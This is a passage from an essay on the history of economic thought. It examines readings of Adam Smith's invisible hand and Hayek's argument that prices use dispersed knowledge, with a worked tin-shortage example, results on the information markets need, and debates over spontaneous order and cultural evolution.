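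This theorem addresses Smith's question of how self-interest could benefit the public, but its answer differs from his. The proof does not rely on a merchant's unease about his cargo in Königsberg, as Smith's argument does. Smith measures success by total exchange value, which can rise while some people lose. He says that self-interest "frequently" promotes the public interest, while the theorem holds without exception when its conditions are met. The theorem would also hold if one person owned nearly everything, whereas Smith's landlord passage is about how food gets to people who own no land.

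Wight (2006), in *The Treatment of Smith's Invisible Hand*, also rejects the efficiency reading. He identifies the hand with human instinct, especially the desire for order and wealth, and says that institutions determine whether it does good or harm. On this view, the same instinct moves the landlord and the man of system. This fits *Moral Sentiments* well, where both love contrivance, but is less convincing for the Amsterdam merchant, who seems mainly concerned about the safety of his money.

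Gavin Kennedy, a historian of economics, thought readers had made far too much of the phrase, which he called a "casual metaphor" that applied only to the particular decisions Smith was discussing. Klein and Lucas (2009), in *In a Word or Two, Placed in the Middle*, reply that the words "led by an invisible hand" appear almost exactly at the centre of the first two editions of *The Wealth of Nations*, and at the centre of the final edition of the volumes containing *Moral Sentiments*. In his lectures on rhetoric, Smith had praised the Greek historian Thucydides for expressing his main point in a word or two, sometimes in the middle of the narration.

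This is ingenious, but the phrase came somewhat past the midpoint in the first edition of *Moral Sentiments*, and Klein and Lucas concede that by "middle" Smith may have meant anywhere between the beginning and the end. The words "as in many other cases" are better evidence against Kennedy, because they show that Smith had more than the merchant in mind. But Kennedy is right that Smith did not build a theory around the metaphor.

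The historian Emma Rothschild called the phrase "a mildly ironic joke". Smith had used it for a superstition, and his passage about the landlord's stomach is comic. Cremaschi (2017), in *Adam Smith's irony and the Invisible Hand*, argues that the joke has a serious purpose, which is to mock people's tendency to invent invisible beings and forces. In his lectures on rhetoric, Smith explains ridicule as a combination of something grand with something mean, such as the public interest with a merchant's greed. Cremaschi may be right about Smith's tone, but irony would not change the reasoning about risk and profit.

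Cremaschi also separates the idea that actions have unintended results from the idea that order can emerge spontaneously. Later writers combined the two under Smith's phrase. The merchant's addition to national revenue is an unintended result, but it is not in itself a regular pattern like the paths that walkers wore into the grass at Stuttgart. The network of prices and trades around him is a better candidate for spontaneous order.

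A religious reading has more support. Harrison (2011), in *Adam Smith and the History of the Invisible Hand*, looked for earlier uses of the phrase and found that it was fairly common by Smith's time and most often referred to God. In 1692 the clergyman William Sherlock described God as influencing people's thoughts and passions without an audible voice from heaven, and other writers explained that people could carry out God's purposes in this way without knowing it. Harrison concludes that Smith's readers would almost certainly have thought of God, but he finds it harder to say what Smith believed.

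Denis (2005), in *The Invisible Hand of God in Adam Smith*, calls the invisible hand "unambiguously theological" and thinks that Smith wanted to reconcile people to the world as it is. Denis has good evidence in *Moral Sentiments*. Just after mentioning the invisible hand, Smith writes that Providence did not forget the poor when it divided the earth among a few lords, and that a beggar sunning himself by the road has the security that kings fight for. In the 1790 edition, Smith describes a God who runs the universe to produce the greatest possible quantity of happiness.

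Such passages are much harder to find in *The Wealth of Nations*, and the merchant argument is complete without any mention of the hand. Smith could trust God with the universe and still worry about dulled minds and want a school in every parish, though he would have had little reason to worry if he had thought that all was already for the best. He says that the happiness of the universe is God's business, and that human beings have the humbler task of looking after themselves, their families, their friends and their country.

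Denis sees two possibilities for readers who do not share Smith's faith. An evolutionary process may do what Smith expected of God, or there may be no automatic mechanism, in which case people have to construct one themselves.

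## Hayek: prices as a way to use knowledge nobody has in full

Smith thought a merchant could judge his own situation better than any statesman, but he never explained how so many separate judgements fit together. Friedrich Hayek gave an answer in the 1940s, during a long argument among economists about whether a socialist state could plan production.

### The dispute over planning

Central planning means that one authority directs a whole economy under one plan. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that such planning could not be rational, because a state that owned all the factories and machines would never buy or sell them, so they would have no prices and nobody could compare costs. In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a socialist state could have prices without private owners.

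In Lange's scheme, people choose their own jobs and spend their wages as they like. The state owns the factories, and a Central Planning Board announces prices for machines and materials. Managers have to use the cheapest method of production at those prices and expand output until one more unit costs as much to make as it sells for. The Board raises the price of a material if it runs short and lowers the price if stocks pile up. It can do this by watching the stocks, without knowing what anyone wants steel for.

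Lange credited Mises with showing socialists that they needed prices, and Lange's scheme does answer him, at least on paper. Hayek replied in 1940 that such a Board would change its prices only now and then and would have to set them for broad classes of goods, while a trader can change a price at once and charge differently for goods that differ in quality, place or date of delivery. A quick and patient Board might have met part of this practical objection. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) asked the more basic question of what prices are for.

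By then Hayek thought that politics no longer explained most of the disagreement, since even the Russian revolutionary Leon Trotsky had written that economic accounting was unthinkable without market relations. Hayek also argued that everyone who decides how to use resources is planning. He saw the dispute as being about whether one authority should plan for everybody or many people should plan separately, which he called competition, rather than as a choice between planning and chaos. He also described an arrangement between the two, in which each organized industry plans for itself, and remarked that few people like it when they see it because it is monopoly.

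### What a planner would have to know

Suppose a baker would give up two kilos of sugar for a kilo of butter, and a confectioner would give up a kilo of butter for anything over one kilo of sugar. Both gain if they trade at a rate in between. An allocation is efficient only when no such trades remain, which requires everyone to be willing to trade one good for another at the same rate. Someone who knew everyone's wants and all the available resources could work out such an allocation. Hayek calls that a problem of pure logic, but thinks society faces a different one, because this knowledge is always dispersed among people, and one person's piece of it may contradict another's.

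He thought leading economists overlooked this. Joseph Schumpeter had written that in valuing consumer goods, consumers also value the machines and materials used to make them, so a planner could calculate without a market for machines. Hayek answered that the value of a material also depends on how much of it there is, and that Schumpeter's conclusion follows only for someone who has all these facts in mind at once. He objected similarly to the belief that two Italian economists, Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone, had solved the planner's problem. They had stated the conditions that an efficient economy satisfies, and Pareto himself denied that anyone could find the solution in practice without a market.

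The case for planning is strongest for scientific knowledge, because a committee of experts might have the best of it, if the experts can be chosen well. But much useful knowledge is about particular circumstances of time and place, such as which machine is idle or whose skill an employer is wasting. Hayek mentions a shipper who earns his living by filling cargo space on half-empty tramp steamers. Hayek complained that people look down on anyone who profits from such knowledge, as if it should be free to everyone.

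In *Teaching Notes on Hayek, “The Use of Knowledge in Society”*, the economist David Henderson (2024) describes hiring a repairman because his dishwasher was leaving streaks on the dishes. The repairman took five minutes, recommended powder instead of liquid detergent, and charged the minimum fee of $69.95. Henderson was angry for a few minutes, until he remembered Hayek.

Hayek argues that economic problems arise only because things change. If nothing changed, local knowledge would matter less, since a planner could take years to collect it. A country's total output can look steady from month to month because people keep adjusting, as when one supplier steps in after another fails to deliver. Even a highly mechanized factory needs to be able to buy roof tiles and stationery at short notice. Two managers with the same equipment can have very different costs, and keeping costs down takes much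 of a manager's energy.

Statistics leave out details that a planner needs, because a statistician has to treat things as the same in order to count them. A table may record 400 tonnes of steel sheet although 50 tonnes are rusty, 100 are the wrong thickness and the rest are in a depot behind a flooded road. A builder's decision depends on these details, so Hayek concludes that a planner who works from statistics has to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot". This was a good argument against the planning offices of 1945, but it is weaker against an office that can keep a separate record of every sheet. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think that AI makes such offices possible.

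Leaving the decision to the builder solves only part of the problem. She knows her own site, but she does not know that a railway on another continent has started buying steel. Almost anything that happens in the world could affect what she ought to do, but Hayek argues that she can ignore most of it. She needs to know how hard steel has become to get compared with the alternatives, and she can learn that from its price.

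He adds that even one person who knew everything about a small economy would not reconsider every use of every resource after each small change. Instead, that person would give each resource a number reflecting its importance for all their purposes, and then consult the numbers. Prices let many people do the same when none of them knows everything.

### A shortage of tin

Hayek asks the reader to imagine that somewhere in the world a source of tin has disappeared, or somebody has found a new use for the metal. Most users of tin do not know which has happened, and it does not matter, as long as they use less. Hayek gives no figures, but a small case shows how this works. Suppose four firms each want one unit of tin a week, and four units are for sale.

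| Firm | Most it would pay for one unit | At a price of 18 | At a price of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio maker | 30 | Buys | Buys |
| Organ builder | 27 | Buys | Buys |
| Cannery | 22 | Buys | Does not buy |
| Lamp workshop | 20 | Buys | Does not buy |

As long as four units are for sale, every firm can buy its tin at any price up to 20. Then a mine closes and only two units arrive. At 18 all four firms still want one, so a firm that is about to go without offers more. Above 20 the lamp workshop drops out, and above 22 the cannery does. Any price between 22 and 27 leaves two buyers, the radio maker and the organ builder, who value tin most highly. Their combined value for the two units is 57. If the firms had drawn lots, the winners' combined value would have been 49.5 on average and could have been as low as 42.

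The radio maker does not know that a mine has closed, what an organ pipe is worth or that the cannery exists. It only compares the price with its own figure of 30. The cause of the shortage makes no difference. Suppose the mine stays open but two new firms appear, each willing to pay 40. There are now six firms and four units, so the price again has to be between 22 and 27, and the cannery and the workshop again have to give up their tin.

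Each firm's figure reflects a lot of knowledge. The cannery will pay no more than 22 because its engineer knows that it could switch to glass jars. When it switches, glass becomes more expensive, and a vinegar bottler who has never bought tin starts to use less glass. Hayek emphasises these chains of substitutes. Nobody sees a whole chain, but each person's view overlaps with somebody else's, which is enough for the effects of the shortage to spread.

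The case of the four firms is simpler than most. Each firm knows its own figure, none of them tries to manipulate the price, and the tin harms nobody outside the trade. If a smelter poisons a river, the price of tin does not include the damage unless a law makes the smelter pay. Hayek called the price system a "marvel" because tens of thousands of people move in the right direction without an order from anyone, but he did not claim that they all adjust by exactly the right amount.

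Hayek is less convincing when he writes that users of tin have no interest in the causes of a shortage. The cannery can change to jars only by buying new machinery. If the mine has flooded, tin may be cheap again in a month, and the money spent on machinery will be wasted. If the mine is exhausted, the machinery will pay for itself. Today's price could be 25 in both cases. Contracts for future delivery help, because their prices reflect what traders expect, but somebody has to find out what happened to the mine first.

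Hayek writes that people stumbled upon the price system without understanding it, much as Ferguson had written of political institutions. He says nobody has yet designed an alternative that keeps certain features even critics of the price system value, especially people's freedom to choose their own work and so to use their own knowledge and skill. He does not conclude that the price system is the best possible one.

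### Scattered, tacit and undiscovered knowledge

People who cite Hayek against planning often combine the claims that knowledge is scattered, that some of it is tacit, and that some of it does not exist until people compete. A planner would need to address each of these problems differently.

Most of the argument in the 1945 essay depends only on knowledge being scattered. The cannery's engineer knows about the jars and could explain them in a letter. But millions of such letters would have to reach the planner before they went out of date, and someone would have to read them and work out what they implied together. Faster communication and calculation make this easier.

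Tacit knowledge is know-how that its holder can use but cannot fully put into words. An organ builder may hear that a pipe needs a different alloy without being able to explain how he can tell. Hayek comes close to this idea when he observes how much people have to learn in any occupation after their theoretical training. Henderson guesses that, on a scale of one to ten, a top graduate of Stanford, Yale or Harvard law school would rate no higher than four for knowledge that helps with the job on the first day. Tacit knowledge is hard to collect, but outsiders can sometimes learn part of it. The organ builder could not transfer his skill by filling in a form, even if communication were instant, but an apprentice can acquire some of it by watching him, and anyone who sees what he buys at different prices can infer part of what he knows.

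Hayek made his most radical claim in a 1968 lecture, translated into English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002). He treats competition as a way of discovering facts that would otherwise remain unknown or at least unused. Suppose the cannery's engineer had never thought about glass. Before the shortage, she would have told a planner that the firm could not do without tin. When the price rises and a rival starts selling fruit in jars, she tries them and finds that they work. Only then does 22 become the most the cannery would pay for tin, so a planner could not have learned that figure by asking her earlier.

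According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek*, there is no truth about what prices should be apart from what buyers and sellers learn and decide as they trade. This claim is too strong for the four tin users, because once they have their figures, a definite range of prices works. It is more plausible as an explanation of where the figures come from. The encyclopedia's example is a shopper who stays at home because something seems overpriced, sees other people buying it quickly, and realises they would rather pay the price than go without.

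Laboratories also discover things, and a planner can set up rival teams, but the planner would have to decide which ideas deserve a team. In a market, someone the planner would have turned down can still try their idea if they have money or can persuade an investor.

The discovery claim is hard to test. Beck's *Competition As A Discovery Procedure*, a summary of Hayek's lecture, says competition is important only where its outcomes are unpredictable and mostly different from anything people could have aimed at. Nobody can check such outcomes against the right answer, because if anyone knew it, the competition would be unnecessary. Researchers can still compare whole economies, or run market experiments in which they know the answer and the participants do not.

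If nobody can predict what competition will discover, we can't be sure that the discovery will be good. For this reason, *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013) disputes that rapid innovation proves the benefits of free markets. In 1921, for example, engineers at General Motors found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Motorists bought the new fuel because it worked, but its price did not include the harm from the lead, which poisoned children for decades.

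### How few numbers a market needs

Hayek argued in words, and it was hard to see how to compare prices with every other conceivable way of allocating goods until the economist Leonid Hurwicz found a method. Maskin (2015), who shared a Nobel prize with Hurwicz, reports that the planning dispute directly inspired Hurwicz's work. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information*, Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages to each other or to a "message center", and a rule fixed beforehand assigns an outcome. A market is one mechanism, and a planning office that asks everybody to describe all their wants is another.

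In 1974 Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter used this framework to ask how few numbers a mechanism needs. Segal (2006), in *Communication in Economic Mechanisms*, explains their result with an imaginary announcer who already knows an efficient allocation and only has to prove to an outsider that it is efficient. The announcer proposes prices and a bundle of goods for each person, and each person says only whether their bundle is the best they can afford. If everyone says yes and the bundles add up to the available supply, the allocation is efficient by the first welfare theorem.

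Let N be the number of people and L the number of goods. Only relative prices matter, so the announcer needs L − 1 of them. Each person's bundle takes another L − 1 numbers, because the amount of the last good follows from what the person can afford. The last person simply gets what the others leave, so the announcer has to describe only N − 1 bundles. The total is

(L − 1) + (N − 1)(L − 1) = N(L − 1).

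For 1,000 people and 50 goods, this comes to 49,000 numbers. A complete description of one person's preferences could require infinitely many, since it would have to rank every possible combination of amounts. Mount and Reiter showed that no mechanism of the kind they considered can reach the same outcome with fewer numbers than the market uses.

They assumed that goods are divisible and that preferences are convex, which roughly means that people like mixtures at least as much as extremes. In Segal's version, people also care only about their own consumption, and the mechanism is not allowed to give everything to one person, which would be efficient and require no messages. Mount and Reiter also required messages to vary continuously with people's preferences. Without some such condition, a code could pack several numbers into one, for example by interleaving the digits of 0.12 and 0.34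 to make 0.1324. Walker compared several definitions of informational efficiency in *On the informational size of message spaces*. He found that the result holds under some of them, including the one he considered best, but not under others.

In 1982 James Jordan added that the market is the only mechanism with this property that is also individually rational, meaning that nobody ends up worse off than if they had kept what they started with, however much or little that was. *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) cites his theorem as part of the same literature on convex economies.

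These theorems measure how many numbers people need to check an allocation, but finding that allocation may take much longer. Traders or an auctioneer can search for the right prices by trial and error, but Segal warns that nobody can guarantee a quick result in general. The theorems also assume that everybody answers honestly.

### Why other procedures discover prices too

Nisan and Segal prove that any procedure that always finds an efficient allocation must reveal enough information to work out prices that support it. The result applies even to procedures that never use a price, and to goods that come in whole units, which Mount and Reiter did not cover.

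The tin users show why. Suppose that a planning office asks the four firms any questions it likes and concludes that the radio maker and the organ builder should have the tin. The answers may leave the exact figures uncertain. Let *a* be the lowest figure that either of these two firms could still have, and *b* the highest that the cannery or the workshop could still have. Each firm answers from its own knowledge alone, so the office cannot rule out that *a* and *b* are both true figures. If *b* were higher than *a*, the tin might be going to the wrong firms, and the office could not have reached its conclusion. So *a* must be at least as high as *b*. The office has therefore found a market price, even if it wasn't looking for one, because any price from *b* to *a* would persuade the right firms to buy and the others to stay out.

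In the general theorem, k is an allocation, u_i(k) is its value to person i, and p_i(k) is the price that person i would pay for it. An allocation is efficient if it makes the sum of everyone's values as large as possible. Prices support k if, for every other allocation k′,

u_i(k) − p_i(k) ≥ u_i(k′) − p_i(k′) for every person i, and

Σ p_i(k) ≥ Σ p_i(k′).

The upper line means that nobody would prefer another allocation at these prices, and the lower line means that no other allocation would bring in more revenue. Summing the upper line over everyone and applying the lower one gives Σ u_i(k) ≥ Σ u_i(k′), so k is efficient. The harder part of the proof goes from efficiency to prices and generalises the argument about *a* and *b*. Nisan and Segal assume that people know their own values, answer truthfully and can compensate one another with money, which is worth the same to each of them.

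The prices in this theorem can be much more complicated than those in a shop. They may differ from person to person, and every combination of goods may need its own price. Separate prices for each shoe can't express that someone wants the left shoe only together with the right one. With L different items there are 2^L − 1 combinations, which is more than a billion when L is 30. Nisan and Segal show that dividing the items efficiently between two people can require communicating as many numbers as it takes to describe one person's values in full. Settling for an approximate answer may not reduce the communication much. Selling all the items together to whichever person values them more always achieves at least half of the possible value, but the communication needed to guarantee more than half grows exponentially with L.

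The theorem supports Hayek's view that prices are indispensable. He also stressed how little each person needs to know, but that holds only for some kinds of goods. A single price for each item is enough if the items are substitutes for one another, in a sense that Nisan and Segal define precisely. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer a market to a planning office that asks good questions, since the office would discover the prices too.

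### When knowledge costs money

The cannery learns about glass jars in the course of its business, but a trader who wants to know whether the mine is exhausted has to pay an engineer to inspect it. Grossman and Stiglitz argue in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that prices cannot reveal all such knowledge, because if they did, nobody would pay to acquire it.

In their model, traders can hold a safe asset or a risky one that pays u = θ + ε. A trader can pay c to learn θ, but nobody can learn ε in advance. Traders who know that θ is high buy more of the risky asset and push its price up, so those who have not paid can learn something about θ from the price. They cannot learn it exactly, because the supply of the asset also varies at random, and a high price may result from a small supply instead of a high θ.

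If supply did not vary, the price would reveal θ completely, and nobody would pay c to learn what they could infer from the price for free. But if nobody paid, the price would contain no information about θ, and somebody would gain by paying to learn it, provided c was not too high. Neither situation can last, so the market has no equilibrium.

When supply does vary, more traders pay for information until those who have paid do no better, after the cost, than those who have not. Grossman and Stiglitz work out how much the price then reveals. They measure this by ρ², the squared correlation between the price and θ, which is 1 when the price reveals θ exactly and 0 when it reveals nothing:

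1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n.

Here a measures how strongly traders dislike risk, and n is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. If ac is 0.05 and n is 1, the right-hand side is about 0.105, so the price captures roughly nine-tenths of the variation in θ. A higher cost of information makes the price less informative. The randomness of supply does not appear in the formula. When supply is more random, it is harder to infer from the price what informed traders know, so more people pay for information until the price is as informative as before.

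The formula applies when some traders pay for information and others do not. It assumes that all traders have the same attitude to risk, which does not change with their wealth, and that uninformed traders have learned how prices and returns usually go together. It also assumes that θ, ε and the supply are normally distributed. Grossman and Stiglitz propose seven general conjectures but acknowledge that they could prove them only for this example. Still, the main difficulty, that nobody will pay for information that the price already reveals, does not depend on normal distributions.

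This corrects Hayek's account more than it refutes it. The price of tin can guide the cannery's choice between tins and jars without revealing everything about the mine. A trader who sends an engineer to the mine can recover the engineer's fee only if the price takes some time to reflect what the engineer finds. Hayek's shipper also earns his living from knowledge that others lack.

### Whose wants the price reflects

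Hayek describes society's problem as making the best use of resources for ends "whose relative importance only these individuals know". But in a market, a want counts only as much as the money behind it. Suppose the lamp workshop can pay only 20 for tin because its customers are poor villagers without electricity. They may need light far more than a cathedral needs a new organ. If the villagers became richer and the workshop could pay 40, the price would settle between 27 and 30, and the tin would go to the workshop and the radio maker. The organ builder would go without, although nobody had learned anything new about tin, lamps or organs.

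The theorems about communication give no reason to prefer one distribution of money over another. In Segal's account, the figure of N(L − 1) is the same for any starting distribution in which everybody owns some of each good. If a government could redistribute those goods before trading began, the announcer would need no more numbers than before.

Prices also cannot show whether people have shared the gains equally. Segal considers an object that goes to whichever of two people values it more, with the winner paying the loser half of what it is worth to the winner, so that both gain the same amount. A price can show that the right person has the object. But the same price would show this even if the winner valued the object twice as much, and the loser should then receive twice the payment.

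Hayek did not think unequal purchasing power made market outcomes unjust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his view that there can be no distributive justice "where no one distributes", though he accepted, at least in principle, a minimum income or another safety net. Either way, the villagers' need for light affects the price of tin only if they have money to spend on lamps.

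## Hayek on how far an undesigned order can be controlled

In *Kinds of Order in Society* and the first volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek set out a theory of what people can and cannot control in a society that nobody designed. A government that wants poor villagers to have lamps could order a smelter to supply the lamp workshop with tin, or it could guarantee every household a minimum income and let the villagers decide what to buy. Hayek was willing to accept the minimum income, but his theory rules out the order to the smelter.

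### Crystals and iron filings

In an organization, somebody can decide the details, as when a general sends a particular sergeant to guard a particular bridge. Nobody could make a crystal by putting each molecule in its place, but Hayek points out that people can create the conditions in which one forms. A cook who dissolves enough sugar in hot water and lets it cool slowly will get sugar crystals, but cannot decide where any one molecule goes, or exactly where each crystal forms and how big it grows.

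Hayek's other example is a school experiment. A teacher scatters iron filings on a sheet of paper with a magnet underneath, and the filings link up in chains that follow the curves of the magnetic field. Anyone who knows some physics can predict the general shape of the chains. But the field has infinitely many curves, and which ones the chains follow depends on where each filing lands, how heavy and smooth it is, and how rough the paper is. Hayek thought someone who had all these facts and was able to work with them could predict each filing's behaviour in great detail. The teacher's difficulty is therefore a lack of knowledge, and better instruments would reduce it.

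Hayek writes that relying on spontaneous order in society both extends and limits people's control. They can bring about an order that depends on far more facts than any of them could take in, but they can choose only its general character. The market's order is also abstract, meaning that it consists of relations, such as the one between a good's price and its cost, which can persist while all the firms and customers change. Hayek thought the market offered only a certain probability that these relations would hold as people expected.

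Hayek saw the complexity of modern society as a reason not to plan it, although people sometimes argue that this complexity makes planning necessary. A society that one mind directed could use only the facts that mind could take in, so he thought it would have to be very primitive.

The comparison with a crystal is misleading in one respect, because it doesn't matter to a sugar molecule where it ends up. In a society, the details that Hayek would leave to circumstances include who has a job and which villages have lamps, and people may care about these more than about the general character of the order.

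### Rules and commands

Even a general relies partly on rules. He wants his sergeants to use knowledge that he doesn't have, so he assigns the main tasks by command and leaves the sergeants to carry them out under general instructions. Hayek thinks this mixture works well in an organization, but that it never makes sense to add commands to a spontaneous order, because whoever gives them does not know the circumstances that people were responding to. A minister who sends tin to the lamp workshop because he knows the villagers need light probably does not know which other firm will now go short, or whether it can use something else. "Never" is too strong, though, because in a besieged city everyone knows that the bread is running out, and a governor who rations it is unlikely to be overlooking anything more important.

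Hayek thought lawmakers could do better with general rules that settle what each person may use and make people bear the consequences of using it. Some regularities in behavior exist without law. For example, most people prefer higher pay for the same effort, which already gives the market a certain shape, though Hayek adds that this does not make the result beneficial. Other regularities would make any order impossible. If everybody tried to kill every stranger, or ran away on seeing one, nobody could trade. The order that forms therefore depends heavily on which rules people follow, and laws are the rules they can most easily change on purpose.

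Suppose lawmakers make the smelter pay for poisoning the river. They can predict that the river will be cleaner and that tin will probably cost more, but not that the cannery will switch to glass jars or that a vinegar bottler will then use less glass, because those decisions depend on what each firm knows about its own business. The lawmakers choose the rule and each firm chooses how to respond, but nobody chooses the resulting pattern of tins and jars, even if the firms leave the buying to AI agents.

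Hayek also wanted laws to apply to everybody and to name no person or group, so that people could plan their lives within known limits. Barry objects that very different rules can pass this test. A ban on all lamps would pass, even though it would leave the villagers without light. Hayek even defended conscription, which Barry calls a direct command.

### Whether this counts as human control

Unlike the cook, who stands outside the syrup, lawmakers live in the society whose rules they make. Hayek does not always make clear whether "our" power over a social order means the power of lawmakers or of everybody.

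There is a good case that people control an undesigned order. They write the laws, keep customs going by following them, and make all the decisions about what to buy and sell. If they wanted different things, the result would be different. Hayek compared the liberal's attitude towards society to that of a gardener who creates good conditions for growth (quoted in Viktor Vanberg's *Hayek's Legacy and the Future of Liberal Thought*, 1994). A gardener cannot place each leaf but can decide whether to grow roses or cabbages, and most people would say that this gives the gardener some control over the garden.

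But people can also make every decision themselves and get a result none of them wants. Suppose driving to work in some town is always ten minutes quicker than taking the bus, so everybody drives. The cars hold up the buses and one another, and everybody arrives later than if they had all taken the bus. The drivers' choices fully explain the traffic jam, but it would be strange to say the drivers control it. Hayek knew such cases exist. He thought the law has to enforce some rules because the order exists only if people generally obey them, yet each person would gain by ignoring them.

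The drivers gain some control over the jam if they can work out what causes it and vote for a bus lane, though they still won't decide who takes which bus. People influence the overall result through their own decisions, and they control it to the extent that they can see it and change the rules with some idea of what will follow. Someone with no say in the rules can influence the result only as a customer or a worker.

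John Gray, a British political philosopher, drew a more drastic conclusion from Hayek's premises. Hayek rejected Descartes's idea of a mind that stands outside nature and designs institutions, because he thought the mind had itself developed through cultural evolution. Gray reasons that, if this is true, social order cannot come from anything like conscious control. This is a good argument against the idea that somebody designed society from scratch, since the designer would already have needed a mind that only society could form. But it is a poor argument about particular rules, because people whose minds were formed by an undesigned order can still change parts of it deliberately, as they do when they reform the spelling of their language.

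Many commentators find it inconsistent that Hayek praised institutions that grow without a plan but also wanted to design a constitution. He proposed two elected assemblies, one to direct the government's activities and the other to make only general rules. Servant (2018), in *Spontaneous Growth, Use of Reason, and Constitutional Design*, argues that unplanned growth and deliberate design complement each other. James Buchanan is more critical in *Hayek and the Forces of History*. He believes that people can build and improve the framework in which a market works, and complains that Hayek paid too little attention to the difference between choosing rules and choosing outcomes. That difference is useful but not sharp. Lawmakers who make the smelter pay because they want a clean river are choosing a rule for the sake of one outcome, while leaving the others open.

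### Markets that the state built

In *The Great Transformation* (1944), the economic historian Karl Polanyi argued that free markets had not grown by themselves and that officials had to work hard to create them and keep them open. His main example was England, where Parliament had passed acts that enclosed common land and, in 1834, reformed the Poor Law. Polanyi treated this reform as the start of a competitive labour market. Parishes had been topping up low wages, and the reformers wanted to replace these allowances with relief in workhouses so unpleasant that people would take almost any job to avoid them. He thought that the factory laws and other protections that followed, unlike laissez-faire, were unplanned and came from many people reacting separately to particular harms.

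This reverses the usual story and counts against Hayek's remark that people stumbled upon the price system. But in 1973 Hayek distinguished whether an order is spontaneous from where its rules came from, which answers part of the objection. An order could rest entirely on rules somebody designed and still be spontaneous, because its details would depend on facts the designer did not know. Parliament, for example, reformed the Poor Law but did not decide which labourer would work in which mill.

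Hayek had also accepted much of Polanyi's premise. In a 1947 paper that Vanberg quotes, Hayek described liberalism as a policy that deliberately adopts competition and uses the legal framework to make it as beneficial as possible. Vanberg (1986) similarly writes in *Spontaneous Market Order and Social Rules* that there is no "market as such", only markets under particular sets of rules.

Polanyi's objection is stronger against Hayek's view of responsibility. Hayek held that there can be no distributive justice where nobody distributes. But if lawmakers choose the rules of the labour market and can foresee that some people will go hungry under them, they can hardly say that the hunger is nobody's doing. The objection also weakens the claim that people control a market because they make its rules. In 1834 women and most working men could not vote for the Parliament that reformed the Poor Law,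 so some people were making rules for others. Polanyi's evidence is strongest for national markets in labour and land, and weaker for the markets in which people had bought bread and cloth for centuries.

### Why survival does not show benefit

Hayek thought that the rules lawmakers don't design come from cultural evolution, an idea Caldwell (2000) summarises in *The Emergence of Hayek's Ideas on Cultural Evolution*. In his account, some groups took up practices such as private property, honesty and keeping contracts, often by accident and without understanding their effects. Their members often disliked these practices, which went against older instincts to pursue shared goals within a small group and to distrust strangers. But the groups that followed them grew richer and more numerous, so the practices spread.

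This account explains how rules survive, whereas the tin shortage example showed how people's present actions form an order. Barry complains that Hayek called the two "twin ideas" without saying that they might differ in an important way. Barry sees nothing in law that works as prices do in a market. His example is the British rule that Parliament is sovereign, which evolved without a designer. In his opinion, this rule has done more than any other institution to undermine the rule of law and the market economy in Britain. Even readers who don't share his politics can see the difficulty, which is that a rule can evolve without design and still harm the market order. Barry even suggests that the free market could be a chance mutation in a history that is heading somewhere else.

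Gray objected that Hayek often treats the mere persistence of a tradition as a sign that it must be useful. *Hayek contra Pangloss on Evolutionary Systems* (Whitman, 1998) quotes this criticism and defends Hayek against it. The Spartans' subjection of the helots illustrates Gray's objection, because it lasted for centuries but was bad for the helots.

Vanberg argues that "the survival of the successful", a phrase Hayek used in 1960, is a tautology if success just means survival. One has to know how societies compete to predict which institutions will last, just as one has to know the rules of tennis to predict what sort of player will do well in a tournament. If societies compete by war, rules that produce good soldiers will tend to spread. If people can easily move to a country they prefer, rules that make life pleasant have a better chance.

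Vanberg judges institutions by whether they benefit the people who live under them, and he finds this standard in much of Hayek's work. Whether the institutions that survive meet it is a factual question, and Vanberg thinks that in general they do not. The question matters even more if AI systems come to influence which practices spread. In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), his last major work, Hayek seems to use a different standard. He writes that our rules owe their shape mainly to how well they increased the population, and that "our desires and wishes are largely irrelevant". But a rule could double a population and leave everyone hungrier. Hayek also argues that only a market economy can feed most of the people now alive. That is a better argument, but it depends on what markets do and would hold equally well if markets were new.

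Hayek's best reply to the critics is that he never thought survival proved that something was good. He writes in *The Fatal Conceit* that cockroaches have also survived for a long time, and that he does not claim they have moral value. He had already written in 1960 that a group's moral beliefs may destroy it, and in 1973 that some rules in an evolved legal system may be very bad, so whole sections of the law may need to be revised.

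Whitman adds that biological evolution does not produce perfect results either, though Gray seems to have assumed that it guarantees the survival of useful traits. Perfect adaptation would need unlimited time and an unchanging environment. Humans, for example, still have the muscles their ancestors used to move their ears and locate sounds.

These replies clear Hayek of the charge that he approved of whatever exists, but they also mean that he needs another reason to think a particular rule is good. He can still argue for caution. Nobody fully understands how a society's rules work together, so a reformer who changes one has to take many others for granted. Hayek also opposed giving anyone an exclusive right to experiment, because nobody else could then try something better. Vanberg builds on this, arguing that competition between institutions, like competition between firms, needs rules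 that make it serve the people involved, and that people may have to design those rules. He acknowledges that he is reconstructing Hayek's position, since Hayek never said what the rules should be.

The argument for caution is reasonable when nobody knows what a rule does. It is weaker against making the smelter pay for polluting the river, where the harm is obvious and lawmakers can repeal the rule if it works badly. Hayek did not always follow this argument. Late in life he proposed abolishing governments' long-standing monopoly on money.

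### How Hayek assembled the tradition

Hayek used the same group of earlier writers for different purposes over time. In a 1945 lecture, he presented Mandeville, Hume, Ferguson, Smith and the clergyman Josiah Tucker as "true" individualists, in contrast to French rationalists who followed Descartes. By 1960 he was describing the Scots as the source of an evolutionary view of society. Caldwell attributes the change largely to Hayek's work on psychology. *The Sensory Order* (1952), Hayek's book on perception, treats the brain as a self-organising order. Later that year he started a seminar in Chicago on scientific method, which gave him a chance to learn more about biology. The physicist Enrico Fermi and the geneticist Sewall Wright attended.

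Hayek traces the lineage most fully in *The Results of Human Action but not of Human Design* (1967), an essay that takes its title from Ferguson. He gives Mandeville most of the credit for the modern reaction against rationalism, and continues through Montesquieu and the Scots to Menger. He says Menger finally made clear that the origin of institutions and the way they work are essentially the same problem, since institutions developed as they did because they coordinated people's actions more effectively than the alternatives they displaced. Barry rejects this step, which Hayek presents as the conclusion of a tradition.

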